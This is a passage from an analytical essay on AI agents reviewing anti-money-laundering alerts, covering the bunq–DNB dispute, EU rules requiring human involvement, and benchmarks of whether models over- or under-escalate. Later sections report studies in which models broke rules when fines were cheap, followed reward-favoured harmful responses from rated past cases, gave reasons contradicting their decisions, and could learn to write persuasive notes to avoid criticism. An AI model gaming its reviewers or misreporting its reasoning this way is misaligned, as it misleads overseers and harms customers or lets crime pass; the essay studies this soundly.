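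The parties also disagreed about records. bunq said a missing note does not prove that nobody looked at an alert, because its analysts reviewed alerts in batches and picked a reason for closing them from a standard list. DNB held that a bank bears the risk of its poor records. bunq first mentioned the batches in its objection of June 2025, three years after handing over the files. The lists it attached were undated, and DNB could not match their reference numbers to the alerts or tell what the analysts had found. In mid-2022, some alerts from early 2021 still had a status that, according to bunq, allowed an analyst to wait for the customer's answer.

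So even a supervisor that judges results has to infer them mostly from the bank's records. DNB had to show beyond reasonable doubt that bunq had not monitored the four customers well enough, and thin records made that easier. It did not have to show that any of them had laundered money.

DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed to the court the next month. The fine was not yet final when DNB last updated its notice in December 2025. bunq told Silicon Canals that it remained confident in its position. The AFM, the Dutch conduct regulator, has since fined bunq €170,000 for replying slowly to complaints from fraud victims, which is unrelated to money-laundering checks (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2026).

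### Which automated decisions need a person

From 10 July 2027 the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) will apply directly in every member state. It supplements the general data protection law, as Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, explains. Article 76(5), in the official text on EUR-Lex, lets firms take decisions by automated means, including AI, on three conditions:

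- the system may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's customer due diligence rules;
- a person must intervene meaningfully, to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, whenever the firm decides to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or decrease its checks on someone;
- the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion.

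If an AI agent at a European bank proposes enhanced due diligence for a hotel cleaner who sends money to her parents abroad, a member of staff must take a meaningful part in the decision. The cleaner can ask for the reasons and dispute them. The same applies if the bank wants to close her account. These safeguards protect whole groups of customers from having their accounts closed, provided the staff member does more than approve what the agent suggests.

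The exception keeps reports secret, but it becomes awkward when the same facts lead the bank both to report the cleaner and to close her account, since explaining the closure might reveal the report. Article 76 contains no rule for separating the two, and a cautious bank will probably say very little. A defensive report would then deprive an innocent customer of a useful explanation as well as her privacy.

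Article 76's list of decisions that need a person does not include closing an alert or deciding whether to file a report. If an agent dismisses an alert about the drug dealer's restaurant and leaves the customer's risk rating and checks unchanged, the article does not appear to require a person to review that decision. This makes sense in a chapter on data protection, because a closed alert does not harm the dealer. But an agent could then miss many cases of money laundering without anyone checking its work, since the article requires human review only where a mistake would hurt the customer.

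The first condition could also limit methods like bunq's. Payment records come from the monitoring that the regulation requires, so an agent can presumably use them. A bank would find it harder to justify using data it collected for marketing, such as which offers a customer taps on.

Article 77 partly fills the gap on alerts. A firm must keep a record of its assessment of a possible suspicion, "including the information and circumstances considered", whether or not it files a report. It must generally keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends and may not redact it. American banks do not have to document a decision not to file. If an agent in Europe considers card receipts that are far too small for the restaurant's cash deposits, and the case is closed anyway, the receipts belong in the record. The article does not expressly require the bank to save the agent's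 instructions or the model version, so checking the decision later may still be difficult.

### What AMLA has said about AI

The EU has also created a new authority in Frankfurt, AMLA, to develop common standards and guidelines. It addressed AI most directly in draft guidelines on monitoring, published on 3 June 2026. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, AMLA told firms to consider whether AI would improve their detection of laundering, but added that having the technology does not prove that monitoring works. The test is whether the firm notices relevant risks and escalates them promptly. Firms would also have to explain to supervisors what their tools do and what they produce.

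The draft allowed firms to close alerts automatically, but only where automated analysis showed no sign of suspicious or unusual activity. This limit is partly circular, because an agent that misreads the dealer's account will find nothing suspicious in it and will conclude that it can close the alert. The limit would stop an agent only from closing alerts it had itself marked as doubtful. A firm would need to test closures to catch alerts the agent had wrongly cleared. The draft asked for regular testing that draws on past escalations and reports, and for documented validation when a firm materially changes how it monitors. Replacing the model behind an agent would surely be such a change, and rewriting its instructions might be.

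A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* notes that the draft expected effective human oversight of advanced tools "where appropriate", which leaves firms considerable discretion. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026. Their wording on AI may differ from the draft's.

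AMLA's language on customer checks is more general and rather favourable to firms like bunq. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), finished on 30 September for the European Commission to adopt, describes the provisions as flexible and says they let firms determine "the most effective and proportionate measures". A bank could cite that sentence to defend data analysis, but it would still have to meet the detailed requirements on what information to collect.

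AMLA also published guidelines on 2 December about how firms assess their own risks. *Risque anti-blanchiment*, in Luxembourg's Paperjam, reports that firms will have to show how their controls actually reduce the risk of laundering. This is the right requirement, but it will also produce more documents. *From Rulemaking to Supervision*, published by the training institute EIMF, predicts that firms will struggle to defend any risk-based decision they cannot reconstruct from their records.

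### Open-ended duties and supervisors' habits

When a legal duty is open-ended, the supervisor usually supplies the detail. The law firm Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* remarks that authorities do not always consider the different ways a firm could meet such a duty, particularly with new technology. DNB read "establish the purpose" as "ask the customer", and bunq needed more than three years to get that reading overturned. Banks seldom take their regulators to court, as Allen & Overy point out, so most would have added the question to their forms.

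Openness also makes firms nervous, because they may not learn what was enough until a supervisor criticises their files. After the ruling, the Dutch finance minister left its consequences for supervision largely to DNB. Members of parliament asked, according to the record published by Officiële bekendmakingen, whether firms could also count on prosecutors to support a policy of "no fear of getting it wrong". Compliance officers who don't know the answer will tend to do whatever the supervisor accepted last time.

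Still, detailed duties are worse when the detail is wrong. Dutch firms that had to report payments because of a blacklisted country could not argue that a particular payment was harmless, whereas bunq could at least argue that its method met the law's aim. Open-ended duties therefore seem to give firms more room to serve the law's purpose, as long as the supervisor has to prove that a firm fell short. DNB's conduct gives some support for this, though it is only one supervisor dealing with one bank. In 2019 DNB objected to bunq's method. In 2025 it left the method alone and pointed to payments that bunq had missed, which is an argument much closer to the law's purpose.

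The European rule on automated decisions mixes the two approaches. "Meaningful" is open-ended, and supervisors could come to accept a name and a time stamp as proof that human involvement was meaningful, since those are easy to check. But the requirement to involve a human is fixed. If a bank found that a second, independent model caught more wrongful account closures than its staff did, it could not use bunq's argument to replace the human with the model, because this rule, unlike the one in bunq's case, prescribes the method.

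## Which way AI models err when they review alerts

The EU's new regulation requires a member of staff to take part when a bank closes an account, but apparently not when an agent closes an alert. Much therefore depends on the mistakes agents make when they review alerts alone. The filing rule in the crying-wolf model predicts that banks with cheap agents will report too much, but the language model inside the agent may also tend to escalate or close alerts. If it tends to escalate them, it will add to the over-reporting, whereas if it tends to close them, some criminals will pass the first review and probably never be reviewed again.

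### Seventy-nine alerts and fourteen models

L1 AML Bench, which the company Bretton AI released in December 2026, tests the first review of an alert and is the test closest to a bank's daily work. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that Bretton gave 79 cases to 14 leading models. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate and produced an accurate, defensible record.

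Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 43% of the 79 cases, the most of any model, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 40%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 37%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 34% and 33%. With so few cases, the margin of error on the top score is about 11 percentage points either way, so the order of these five could easily change with a different set of alerts.

All 14 models failed 24 of the cases. The average pass rate was 13% on cases with ten or more counterparties, the people or firms that the customer paid or received money from. This weakness matters because a shell company in the payroll scheme that FinCEN described in June would probably have at least ten.

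The models made the same decision as human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. So in 37% of attempts the model made the right decision but fell short on reasoning or documentation, and in 35% it made the wrong decision. Poor reasoning and documentation therefore explain at least as much of the low pass rate as wrong decisions do. Randall misreads the score in concluding that "at best, AI catches less than half".

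It is harder to say whether 65% is good, because that depends on the mix of cases. If the analysts had escalated 51 of the 79, a program that escalated every case without reading it would also have matched their decisions 65% of the time.

Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly flagged harmless activity. This is the most relevant result for the worry about defensive filing, because if language models had a strong built-in tendency to escalate to be safe, nearly all of them should have erred the other way.

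However, the result is weak evidence of the opposite tendency, because 14 coin tosses give eight or more heads about 40% of the time. The mix of cases matters here too, if "more often" refers to the number of errors. With 51 cases to escalate and 28 to close, a model that got 35% of each kind wrong would miss about 18 and wrongly flag about 10. It would appear to lean toward closing alerts even though its error rate was the same for both kinds.

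Bretton also sorted the wrong decisions by cause. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the errors were in judgement rather than about the data. The models had mostly found the relevant facts but drawn the wrong conclusion, so access to more records would not help much in those cases.

Bretton has a commercial interest in the finding that general-purpose models do poorly on their own. In *AI-native financial crime operations*, it offers to complete banks' alert investigations and KYC reviews "with AI agents and experienced investigators". This doesn't make the figures wrong, but a bank choosing between Bretton and a model it could run itself should want to see the cases behind them.

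### When the right answer is an analyst's decision

The benchmark scores a model's decisions against those of human analysts, who may escalate cases defensively. Suppose the analysts escalated 40 of the 79 cases, including 10 where they saw nothing wrong with the customer but did not want to be the one who closed the alert. A perfect model, which escalated only where the facts pointed to crime, would close those 10. It would be scored as missing a quarter of the necessary escalations and flagging nobody wrongly. Some of the eight models that seemed to miss too much may have been closing alerts that analysts had escalated only to protect themselves.

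The opposite distortion is also possible. An analyst who is behind on a quota may close the alert on the drug dealer's restaurant after a glance at the deposits. A model that compares the cash with the card receipts and escalates the alert would then be scored as raising a false alarm.

Finding out which distortion is larger requires knowing which customers were criminals, and banks seldom learn that. Research that uses real bank records has the same problem. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* used payments from Norway's largest financial group, whose compliance team had marked the suspicious ones. The authorities decided separately which cases were laundering, and the researchers never received those decisions.

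One way round this is to test agents on crimes that have already come to light. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a test with a confusingly similar name, uses 24 real cases and 5.05 million transfers on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. An agent starts from a few clues and has to work out where the money went. The researchers then compare its answer with what is known about the case, which is a firmer standard than an analyst's opinion. But every case is an actual incident, so the test measures how well an agent follows money once somebody suspects a crime, and provides little evidence of whether it would have closed the alert.

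The demand for a defensible record causes a different problem, because a single pass mark cannot separate a record that would mislead an investigator from one that would only annoy an examiner. Part of the demand is useful. If an agent escalates the dealer's restaurant and invents a deposit in its note, it should fail, because the next reviewer will waste time or reach a wrong conclusion. But a note can be accurate and sufficient for an investigator and still lack things an examiner likes to see, such as a sentence on every red flag the reviewer considered and dismissed.

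This matters most if suppliers start to use the benchmark to improve their agents. In 37 of every 100 attempts, the agent made the correct decision but failed because of the written record, so the quickest way to raise the score is to write better notes. A supplier could in principle raise the average from 28% to 65% without changing any decisions. Customers want this kind of improvement. Bretton's *AI-native managed services for AML* introduces a manager who leads the review process "that keeps client work consistent and defensible".

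### A sanctions test that passed by mistake

Sanctions screening has clearer answers, because a customer either is the person on the list or is someone else. This let Huyut (2026) measure each kind of error separately in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, made up 12,200 customer records. In 1,200 of them, the customer was a person on the British or EU sanctions lists, with the name written as a Turkish bank might record it, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. The other 11,000 customers were not on the lists. Some had a listed person's name but a quite different date of birth, and others had the same date of birth and a similar family name.

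Name-matching software compared the customers with the lists and raised 5,823 alerts. Three open-weight models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, then reviewed each alert under a written policy of 291 words. A bank can download open-weight models and run them on its own computers. The policy allowed a reviewer to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else, either because the dates of birth conflicted or because the names were different. Small slips in a date, such as a swapped day and month, and different spellings of the same name did not count as evidence. The reviewer had to escalate every other alert.

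Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert if the birth dates conflicted under the policy and otherwise escalated it. The rule escalated 18% of the innocent customers who had an alert. DeepSeek's model escalated 12.5% of them, Qwen's 5.2% and Gemma's 0.4% (7 people out of 1,653). The models did better because they could also compare names, whereas the rule escalated every innocent customer who shared a listed person's birthday, however different their family names were.

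The models also missed between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had an alert. All three met a safety standard that Huyut had registered before the test so that nobody could adjust it to suit the results. The standard required a model's miss rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the rule's, after allowing for statistical error.

Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed 1.8% of the listed people. It should have missed none, because the design gave none of them a conflicting date of birth. The cause was a mistake in the program that generated the customers. To create a harmless slip, the program changed one digit of the day of birth, but if the new day was 0 or above 28, it wrote 18 instead. For a person born on the 30th, this changed both digits, which is a conflict under the policy.

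The mistake affected 21 customers. The rule cleared them, as the policy required, but the test counted each one as a missed case. The models broke the policy by escalating nearly all of them, and the test counted those escalations as correct. With these customers excluded, the rule missed nobody, while the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. Allowing for statistical error, the true gap could be as large as 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and all three models failed the safety test.

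So 21 customers out of 12,200 reversed the conclusion. A smaller trial run had included two of them, and the rule's miss rate there was also 1.8%, but Huyut did not look into it at the time. He found the mistake only because he knew in advance that the rule should be perfect. A benchmark built on analysts' judgements can't be checked against a rule known to be perfect, so there is reason to be careful with small differences on L1 AML Bench.

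The three models missed people for different reasons. DeepSeek usually treated a small error in the date as a conflict, although the policy expressly ruled this out. Gemma mostly treated a typing error or a change in word order as a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen cleared the customer despite writing that the name and date were compatible, so a reviewer who checked only its reasons would have found nothing wrong.

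The models also erred in different directions under identical instructions. DeepSeek's model made 206 false alarms and missed 21 listed people, while Gemma made 7 false alarms and missed 17. A bank that switched from DeepSeek's model to Gemma without changing its policy would escalate far fewer innocent customers. It might take this for a pure improvement, because it wouldn't see the missed matches until someone tested for them.

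The name-matching software, which runs before any model sees an alert, failed to raise one for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, more than three times as many as the worst model missed. In 62 of these cases, the customer had an Arabic name in Turkish spelling. A bank that tested only its agent would overlook these misses.

Huyut's customers were synthetic. The models were of moderate size and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models may do better. Sanctions alerts are also easier to review than most, because the policy defined a match in 291 words, and nobody could define what makes a restaurant suspicious as precisely.

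### What better evidence does to both errors

An earlier study, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, April 2026), came closer to testing that harder kind of judgement. It had language models decide whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate alerts about unusual payments. It reported precision, the share of escalated alerts that were truly suspicious, and recall, the share of truly suspicious alerts that the model escalated.

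A model that saw only a summary of the alert and the payments reached a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.60, so about seven in ten of its escalations were false alarms and it failed to escalate four in ten of the suspicious alerts. The recall figure slightly understates the model's performance, because an alert it marked "monitor" counts as missed even though the bank would have kept watching the customer.

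The researchers then let the system look up the customer's profile, the bank's policies, descriptions of common laundering methods and similar past cases before deciding. The model had to cite the evidence it used. Precision rose to 0.49 and recall to 0.73. When they added a check that altered a key fact and reran the case to see whether the decision changed, precision reached 0.53 and recall 0.75.

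Both errors fell together, which greater caution alone would not explain. A reviewer who only becomes more cautious escalates more of everything, so misses fall but false alarms rise. Learning more about each customer can reduce both. An agent that escalates too many restaurants because it cannot see their card receipts needs those receipts. Telling it to be less cautious will cut the false alarms, but it will also let the dealer through.

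The study's simple threshold-based rule escalated too many alerts. Its recall of 0.78 was the highest of any method, but its precision was only 0.18, so more than four in five of its escalations were false alarms.

These figures have the same weakness as Bretton's, but to a greater degree. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues modelled the main data set on 20,000 real alerts at the Danish bank Spar Nord (*A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, 2023). An alert counts as suspicious if the bank reported it to the authorities, and as harmless if the bank dismissed it. So if Spar Nord filed defensively, a model has to do the same to score well.

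The data also leave out most of what a reviewer would want to know. Each payment has a time, a direction, a type such as cash or card, and an amount on an artificial scale. The data include nothing like the number of tables in a restaurant. When Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues trained six ordinary statistical models on the data, the best scored 64% on a measure where guessing gets 50% and a perfect model gets 100%. The methods in the triage study seem to have done better, possibly because Torres and colleagues also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among invented payments. Planted patterns may be easier to find than a bank's past decisions are to predict.

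Torres and colleagues describe their models only as a large general-purpose one and a smaller, cheaper one, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current agents. The effect of retrieving evidence is more likely to apply to them, because it comes from comparing the same kind of model with and without the customer's details.

### From the test to a real queue of alerts

About 17% of the alerts in the Danish data set ended in a report. The share is much lower in practice, and Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues cite research in which 95% to 98% of alerts were false. The same model would therefore produce different results at a bank.

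If 17% of the test alerts were suspicious, the precision and recall of the model without retrieved evidence imply that it escalated about 27% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only 300 of 10,000 alerts (3%) were suspicious, the model would escalate 180 of the suspicious alerts and miss the other 120. It would also escalate about 2,650 harmless alerts, so only about 6% of its escalations would be justified, compared with 31% in the test.

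This model misses 40% of suspicious alerts and wrongly escalates 27% of harmless ones, so by rate it errs toward missing cases. But it also produces 22 false alarms for each missed case. The head of the team that receives its escalations would say that it reports far too much, while a prosecutor looking into one of the 120 missed cases would say that it reports too little. Anyone describing which way a model errs has to specify whether they are comparing error counts or error rates, and on what mix of cases.

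### Fraud scenarios and risk ratings

Another commercial test reports only overall accuracy, not whether the models rated risk too high or too low. Cove Labs, which evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. It checked whether they could spot potential financial crime and recommend the right next steps. Even the best model gave the wrong risk rating in a third of cases, O'Donoghue reports in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*. Fintech Brainfood's *The Benchmark Will Eat Finance* reports accuracy between 46% and 53% for the other three.

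These scores are poor, and with 110 scenarios the differences among the three weaker models are not meaningful. The scores also do not show whether the models tend to rate risk too high or too low, because both errors count equally. A hotel cleaner rated "high" instead of "low" would face extra checks and might lose her account. If the dealer's restaurant were rated "low" instead of "high", nobody would look at it closely.

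The experts who wrote the scenarios also decided the correct ratings. An advantage of a written scenario is that the writer can decide who is guilty, but the writer has also already picked out the facts worth mentioning, which is a large part of the work on a real alert.

### Do the models over-report?

The table gives both error rates for the two tests that measured them separately. The sanctions figures for missed cases exclude the 21 faulty customers. The false-alarm figures for the triage study are calculated from its precision and recall, assuming that 17% of the alerts were suspicious.

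| Test and reviewer | False alarms (share of harmless cases escalated) | Missed cases (share of suspicious cases not escalated) |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, simple rule | 18% | 0% |
| Sanctions, DeepSeek | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| Sanctions, Qwen | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| Sanctions, Gemma | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Triage, simple rule | 73% | 22% |
| Triage, model alone | 27% | 40% |
| Triage, model with retrieved evidence | 16% | 27% |

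In both tests, every model raised fewer false alarms than the simple rule and missed more cases. This is the most consistent result so far, and it is evidence against the fear that language models escalate everything to be safe. A bank that uses a model to clear the alerts from an existing rule should expect a shorter queue and to miss some cases the rule caught. But rules of this kind are crude, and almost any reviewer with some discretion, including the human analysts banks employ for this work, would also raise fewer false alarms and miss more cases.

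L1 AML Bench is the only test that compares models with analysts. The models split eight to six on which way they erred, and the analysts' own decisions served as the correct answers. These tests therefore don't show whether models over-report in general. The direction of error depends on which model the bank uses, how much it lets the model see, what the model replaces and how many of the alerts are real. The best evidence for this is the sanctions test, where the balance of errors changed with the model even though the policy and the alerts stayed the same.

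All of these results also come from tests in which mistakes had no consequences for the model. An agent at a bank may well have spent a year receiving comments from a quality-control team that disliked closed alerts, but none of the tested models had.

The tests described here also didn't ask a model to decide whether to file a report, which is the step where defensive filing takes place. After an escalation, a colleague can still close the case. The pressures on escalation and filing can differ within one bank. Its agent may close 2% of the alerts it should have escalated, as in the sanctions test, while easier drafting leads the bank to file on nearly every case that remains. That bank would miss more criminals than before and report more innocent people, and the rising number of reports would hide the missed criminals.

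## Wording, purpose and the feedback an agent receives

An agent that reviews alerts works from written rules, and a rule's wording can conflict with its purpose. Experiments with everyday rules suggest that models recognise purpose much as people do. Without that ability, a compliance agent would work to satisfy the audit rather than the rule's purpose from the start. But the instructions, examples and criticism that an agent receives at a bank can still lead its decisions away from a purpose it can recognise.

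### New shoes and dirty feet

Suppose the owner of a flat bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A visitor may break the rule's wording, defeat its purpose, do both, or neither.

| | Floor gets dirty | Floor stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor wears shoes | Dirty boots | Brand-new shoes |
| Visitor is barefoot | Very dirty feet | Clean feet |

The dirty boots and the clean feet are easy cases. The new shoes and the dirty feet show the relative weight someone gives to the text and the purpose.

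Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave stories of this design to 115 people and four language models in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, first released in March 2025. Besides shoes, the stories concerned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and the shooting of wild animals. Each person or model rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the character had broken the rule. Some of the stories were already online, where a model might have learned the answers, so the researchers also wrote matching stories after the models' training data ended.

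Both the text of a rule and its purpose affected the ratings given by people and by all four models. In the new stories, breaking the text raised people's ratings by about 2.8 points and the models' by 2.6 to 3.5. Defeating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 2.4 to 3.2 points. The researchers later tested four newer, smaller models. These models' ratings followed people's averages closely (a typical correlation of 0.91), but the text affected their ratings more than the purpose did with every prompt wording the researchers tried.

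Individual models could still differ a lot. In a yes-or-no version, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in at least 89% of the cases like the new shoes and in at most 24% of those like the dirty feet. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates were much closer together, at 54% to 70% for the first kind and 46% to 49% for the second. Both models are old now. Among models released by July 2026, more room to reason made little difference in most cases, though Claude Sonnet 5 relied slightly less on the text when it had that room.

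A bank's procedure can have the same gap between wording and purpose. Suppose it requires reviewers to escalate any customer who makes three cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 in a month. Reviewers would have to escalate a busy restaurant that deposits its legitimate takings of $9,600 every weekend. They could pass over a drug dealer who has heard about the procedure and deposits $7,000 at a time. The legal filing test does cover the dealer, because it depends on whether the bank has reason to suspect a crime, so the gap is only in the bank's simplified version of the test.

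### Following the letter too closely

Recognising a purpose in a story is easier than acting on it against an explicit instruction. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, describes an experiment by DiSorbo and colleagues in which a model with $10 to buy flour almost always refused to pay $10.01. Khan wrote 20 scenarios of this sort and gave them to GPT-4o. In one, a company needs a laptop for a new employee, but the budget is $1,500 and the price is $1,501.50.

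With a plain question, GPT-4o made the sensible choice in 16 of the 20 scenarios. When Khan told it to think step by step, it got only 15 right, because it sometimes used the steps to argue more persuasively for following the rule. Khan then wrote a prompt that made the model state the goal behind the task, decide whether the rule was a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the harm from following the rule with the harm from breaking it. With this prompt, it got 19 right.

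The gain of three scenarios out of 20 is small, and Khan had decided beforehand which answers were sensible. The idea also has limited use in compliance, because Khan's prompt makes rules with legal implications hard constraints, as a bank would want for the duty to report. The prompt could help with the bank's own simplified rules, such as the three-deposit procedure, if the bank tells the agent which rules come from the law and which it adopted for convenience.

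Newer models can be stricter still when given real law to apply. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed damages for a car accident. Kansas capped damages for pain and similar harm at $250,000, and the injured passenger would otherwise have received $750,000. The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, while GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs.

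The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%. GPT-5 did not underapply it in this way, though its predecessor GPT-4o had to some extent. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study of a war crimes appeal, found that GPT-4o also followed precedent more closely than professional judges did, and behaved more like a law student.

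Half of the accident cases used a fixed rule that applies the law of the place of the accident, and the other half used an open standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experiment's designers expected the standard to lead to the state where both people lived, and GPT-5 reached that answer 100 times out of 100. Posner and Saran point out that a judge who decided otherwise may have been using discretion that the standard allows. In the law on SARs, the $5,000 minimum is a fixed rule and "reason to suspect" is an open standard. An agent that always resolves that standard the same way is in practice applying a rule of its own instead.

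*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most models leaned toward a broad, purpose-based reading when they judged whether a text complied with a rule, though this tendency varied by model and rule. It would therefore be wrong to describe language models in general as literal-minded.

The wording of a rule sometimes has little effect on a model's decisions. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then deleted the rule that governed each case. The models changed about 5% of their verdicts. When the rule's obligations were reversed, so that "must" became "must not", they changed about 7%. The four general-purpose models were almost as accurate without the rule as with it, so most cases were probably easy enough to decide from the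 facts and what the models had learned in training. If a bank rewrites a procedure and its agent's decisions don't change, the agent may also be relying on the facts and its training rather than the procedure.

### How an agent's decisions can drift

Drift here means that an agent's decisions gradually move toward following the letter of a rule or satisfying the audit. This can happen without the model misunderstanding anything, and the bank can cause it in at least five ways.

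A bank's manual is partly based on examiners' past complaints. When someone pastes it into the agent's instructions, the steps usually come without the reasons for them. For example, the step "confirm that the file contains a site visit form" exists because somebody should visit the customer's business, but the agent can complete it by finding a blank form.

Details about enforcement can also change whether an agent obeys a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Most models always obeyed when told only that the regulation required this. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, which made breaking the rule cheaper. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100%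 to 34%, while five of the 12 models still obeyed every time. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely.

In effect, some models had started to treat the duty as a choice between complying and paying a fine. If a bank's agent did the same only because its instructions mentioned the fines, it would be applying the filing rule from the crying-wolf model to each alert, and it would probably escalate more.

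Many agents look up similar past cases before they decide. A bank's past cases may include those of honest firms that it dropped to save money.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave models a set of rated past cases and then a new request. The past cases made one kind of response, such as giving refunds or offering reassurance, look successful. In one medical case, the model suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time chose the response favored by past ratings, against someone's real interests, in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the past cases.

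The change could be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, the agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Telling agents to use past cases only for reference lowered the average rate of bad decisions from 72% to 51%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar shift in 11 newer models and that changing the prompt again helped only to a limited extent. The test cases were designed to elicit bad decisions, so the percentages don't predict what would happen at a bank. But the tests show that a few rated examples can override the good judgement a model shows without them.

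A quality team marks the closure note because that takes minutes, whereas checking the decision means redoing the investigation. The team's checklist may award a point for each red flag the note mentions, and an agent tuned on those points will learn to mention red flags.

When an examiner faults a bank's handling of a closed alert, the bank will want to prevent a repeat. A human team might get a training session that people half remember, but an agent gets a permanent line in its instructions. That line applies to every customer who shares the feature the examiner noticed, although the criticism was about only one. Unnecessary reports rarely lead to corrections, because hardly anyone complains about them.

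**Reinforcement learning.** This form of training changes the model itself. The model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a closed alert earns one point, an escalation earns nothing, and a closure that a reviewer criticises loses 20 points. Closing then pays only if

*1 − 20 × p > 0*

where *p* is the chance of criticism. The model will learn to close an alert when *p* is below 5% and to escalate it otherwise. The customer's guilt appears nowhere in the formula, except so far as it affects what the reviewer thinks. There is also a second way to score well. Instead of escalating, the model can lower *p* by writing a more persuasive note, including for a closure that was wrong.

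An ordinary bank usually buys its model and is unlikely to train it like this, but its supplier might. The effects are also harder to reverse than those of a bad instruction. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on tasks the models had set for themselves gradually became less safe, even where the tasks contained nothing harmful. A further round of safety training repaired only part of the damage.

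### Seven rounds of feedback

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank's agent reviews 10,000 alerts in each round, and 300 of them involve crime. Staff file a report on everything the agent escalates, because the draft is ready and refusing to file feels risky. At the start, the agent escalates 500 alerts, and 200 of them involve crime.

After each round, reviewers read 200 of the closed alerts and none of the filed reports. They criticise five closures, some because the agent missed a crime and others because the note seems to lack detail. For each one, the bank adds an instruction such as "escalate if a cash business has changed its opening hours". Each instruction makes the agent escalate another 300 alerts that it would have closed, so the number of reports grows by 1,500 a round. A few of the additional alerts involve actual crime, though fewer each time.

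After the fourth round, the managers change course because staff now spend nearly 1,100 hours a round reading and approving reports, at ten minutes each, compared with 83 at the start. They begin to score the agent on how many alerts it closes per hour, count every escalation against it, and instruct it to close an alert if there is a plausible lawful explanation.

| Round | Reports filed | Share of alerts reported | Real cases reported | Share of reports that are useful | Real cases missed |
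|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 5% | 200 | 40% | 100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 20% | 230 | 11.5% | 70 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 35% | 250 | 7.1% | 50 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 50% | 265 | 5.3% | 35 |
| 4 | 6,500 | 65% | 275 | 4.2% | 25 |
| 5 (speed rewarded) | 3,000 | 30% | 215 | 7.2% | 85 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 10% | 130 | 13% | 170 |
| 7 | 300 | 3% | 60 | 20% | 240 |

After four rounds, the bank reports 75 more real cases than at the start, but also 5,925 more innocent ones, or 79 for each additional real case. If the financial intelligence unit can look into only 500 reports and cannot rank them, it finds 200 real cases at the start and about 21 after the fourth round.

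The reviewers cannot notice this, because they never see a filed report and their sample gives them little reason to stop. A sample of 200 closed alerts contains about two missed crimes at the start and still about one and a half after the fourth round, because the number of closed alerts has fallen almost as fast as the number of missed crimes among them. Each round of review therefore finds roughly as much to criticise as the last, and each criticism looks justified.

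The speed target then pushes the agent the other way, toward closing cases. The agent can find a plausible lawful explanation for almost any restaurant's transactions. It gains most by quickly closing the cases that take longest to work out, such as a shell company with a dozen counterparties, and these are also more likely to be real. By the seventh round the bank misses 240 of the 300 real cases.

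The management report for that round would still look rather good. The backlog has gone, the agent is fast, and one report in five is useful, the highest share since the start. A bank that judged its agent only by that share would conclude that it had fixed the problem. It has to count both errors, so it has to look at closed alerts and filed reports together.

The underlying model stayed the same throughout. The bank shifted the model's decisions in both directions with a few dozen lines of text and a change of target.

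### Agents that respond to what is accepted or measured

Real experiments have produced similar shifts, but none of those described here involved anti-money-laundering work. They used programming problems, office tasks and simulated purchases, and most put models under more pressure than a normal day at a bank would.

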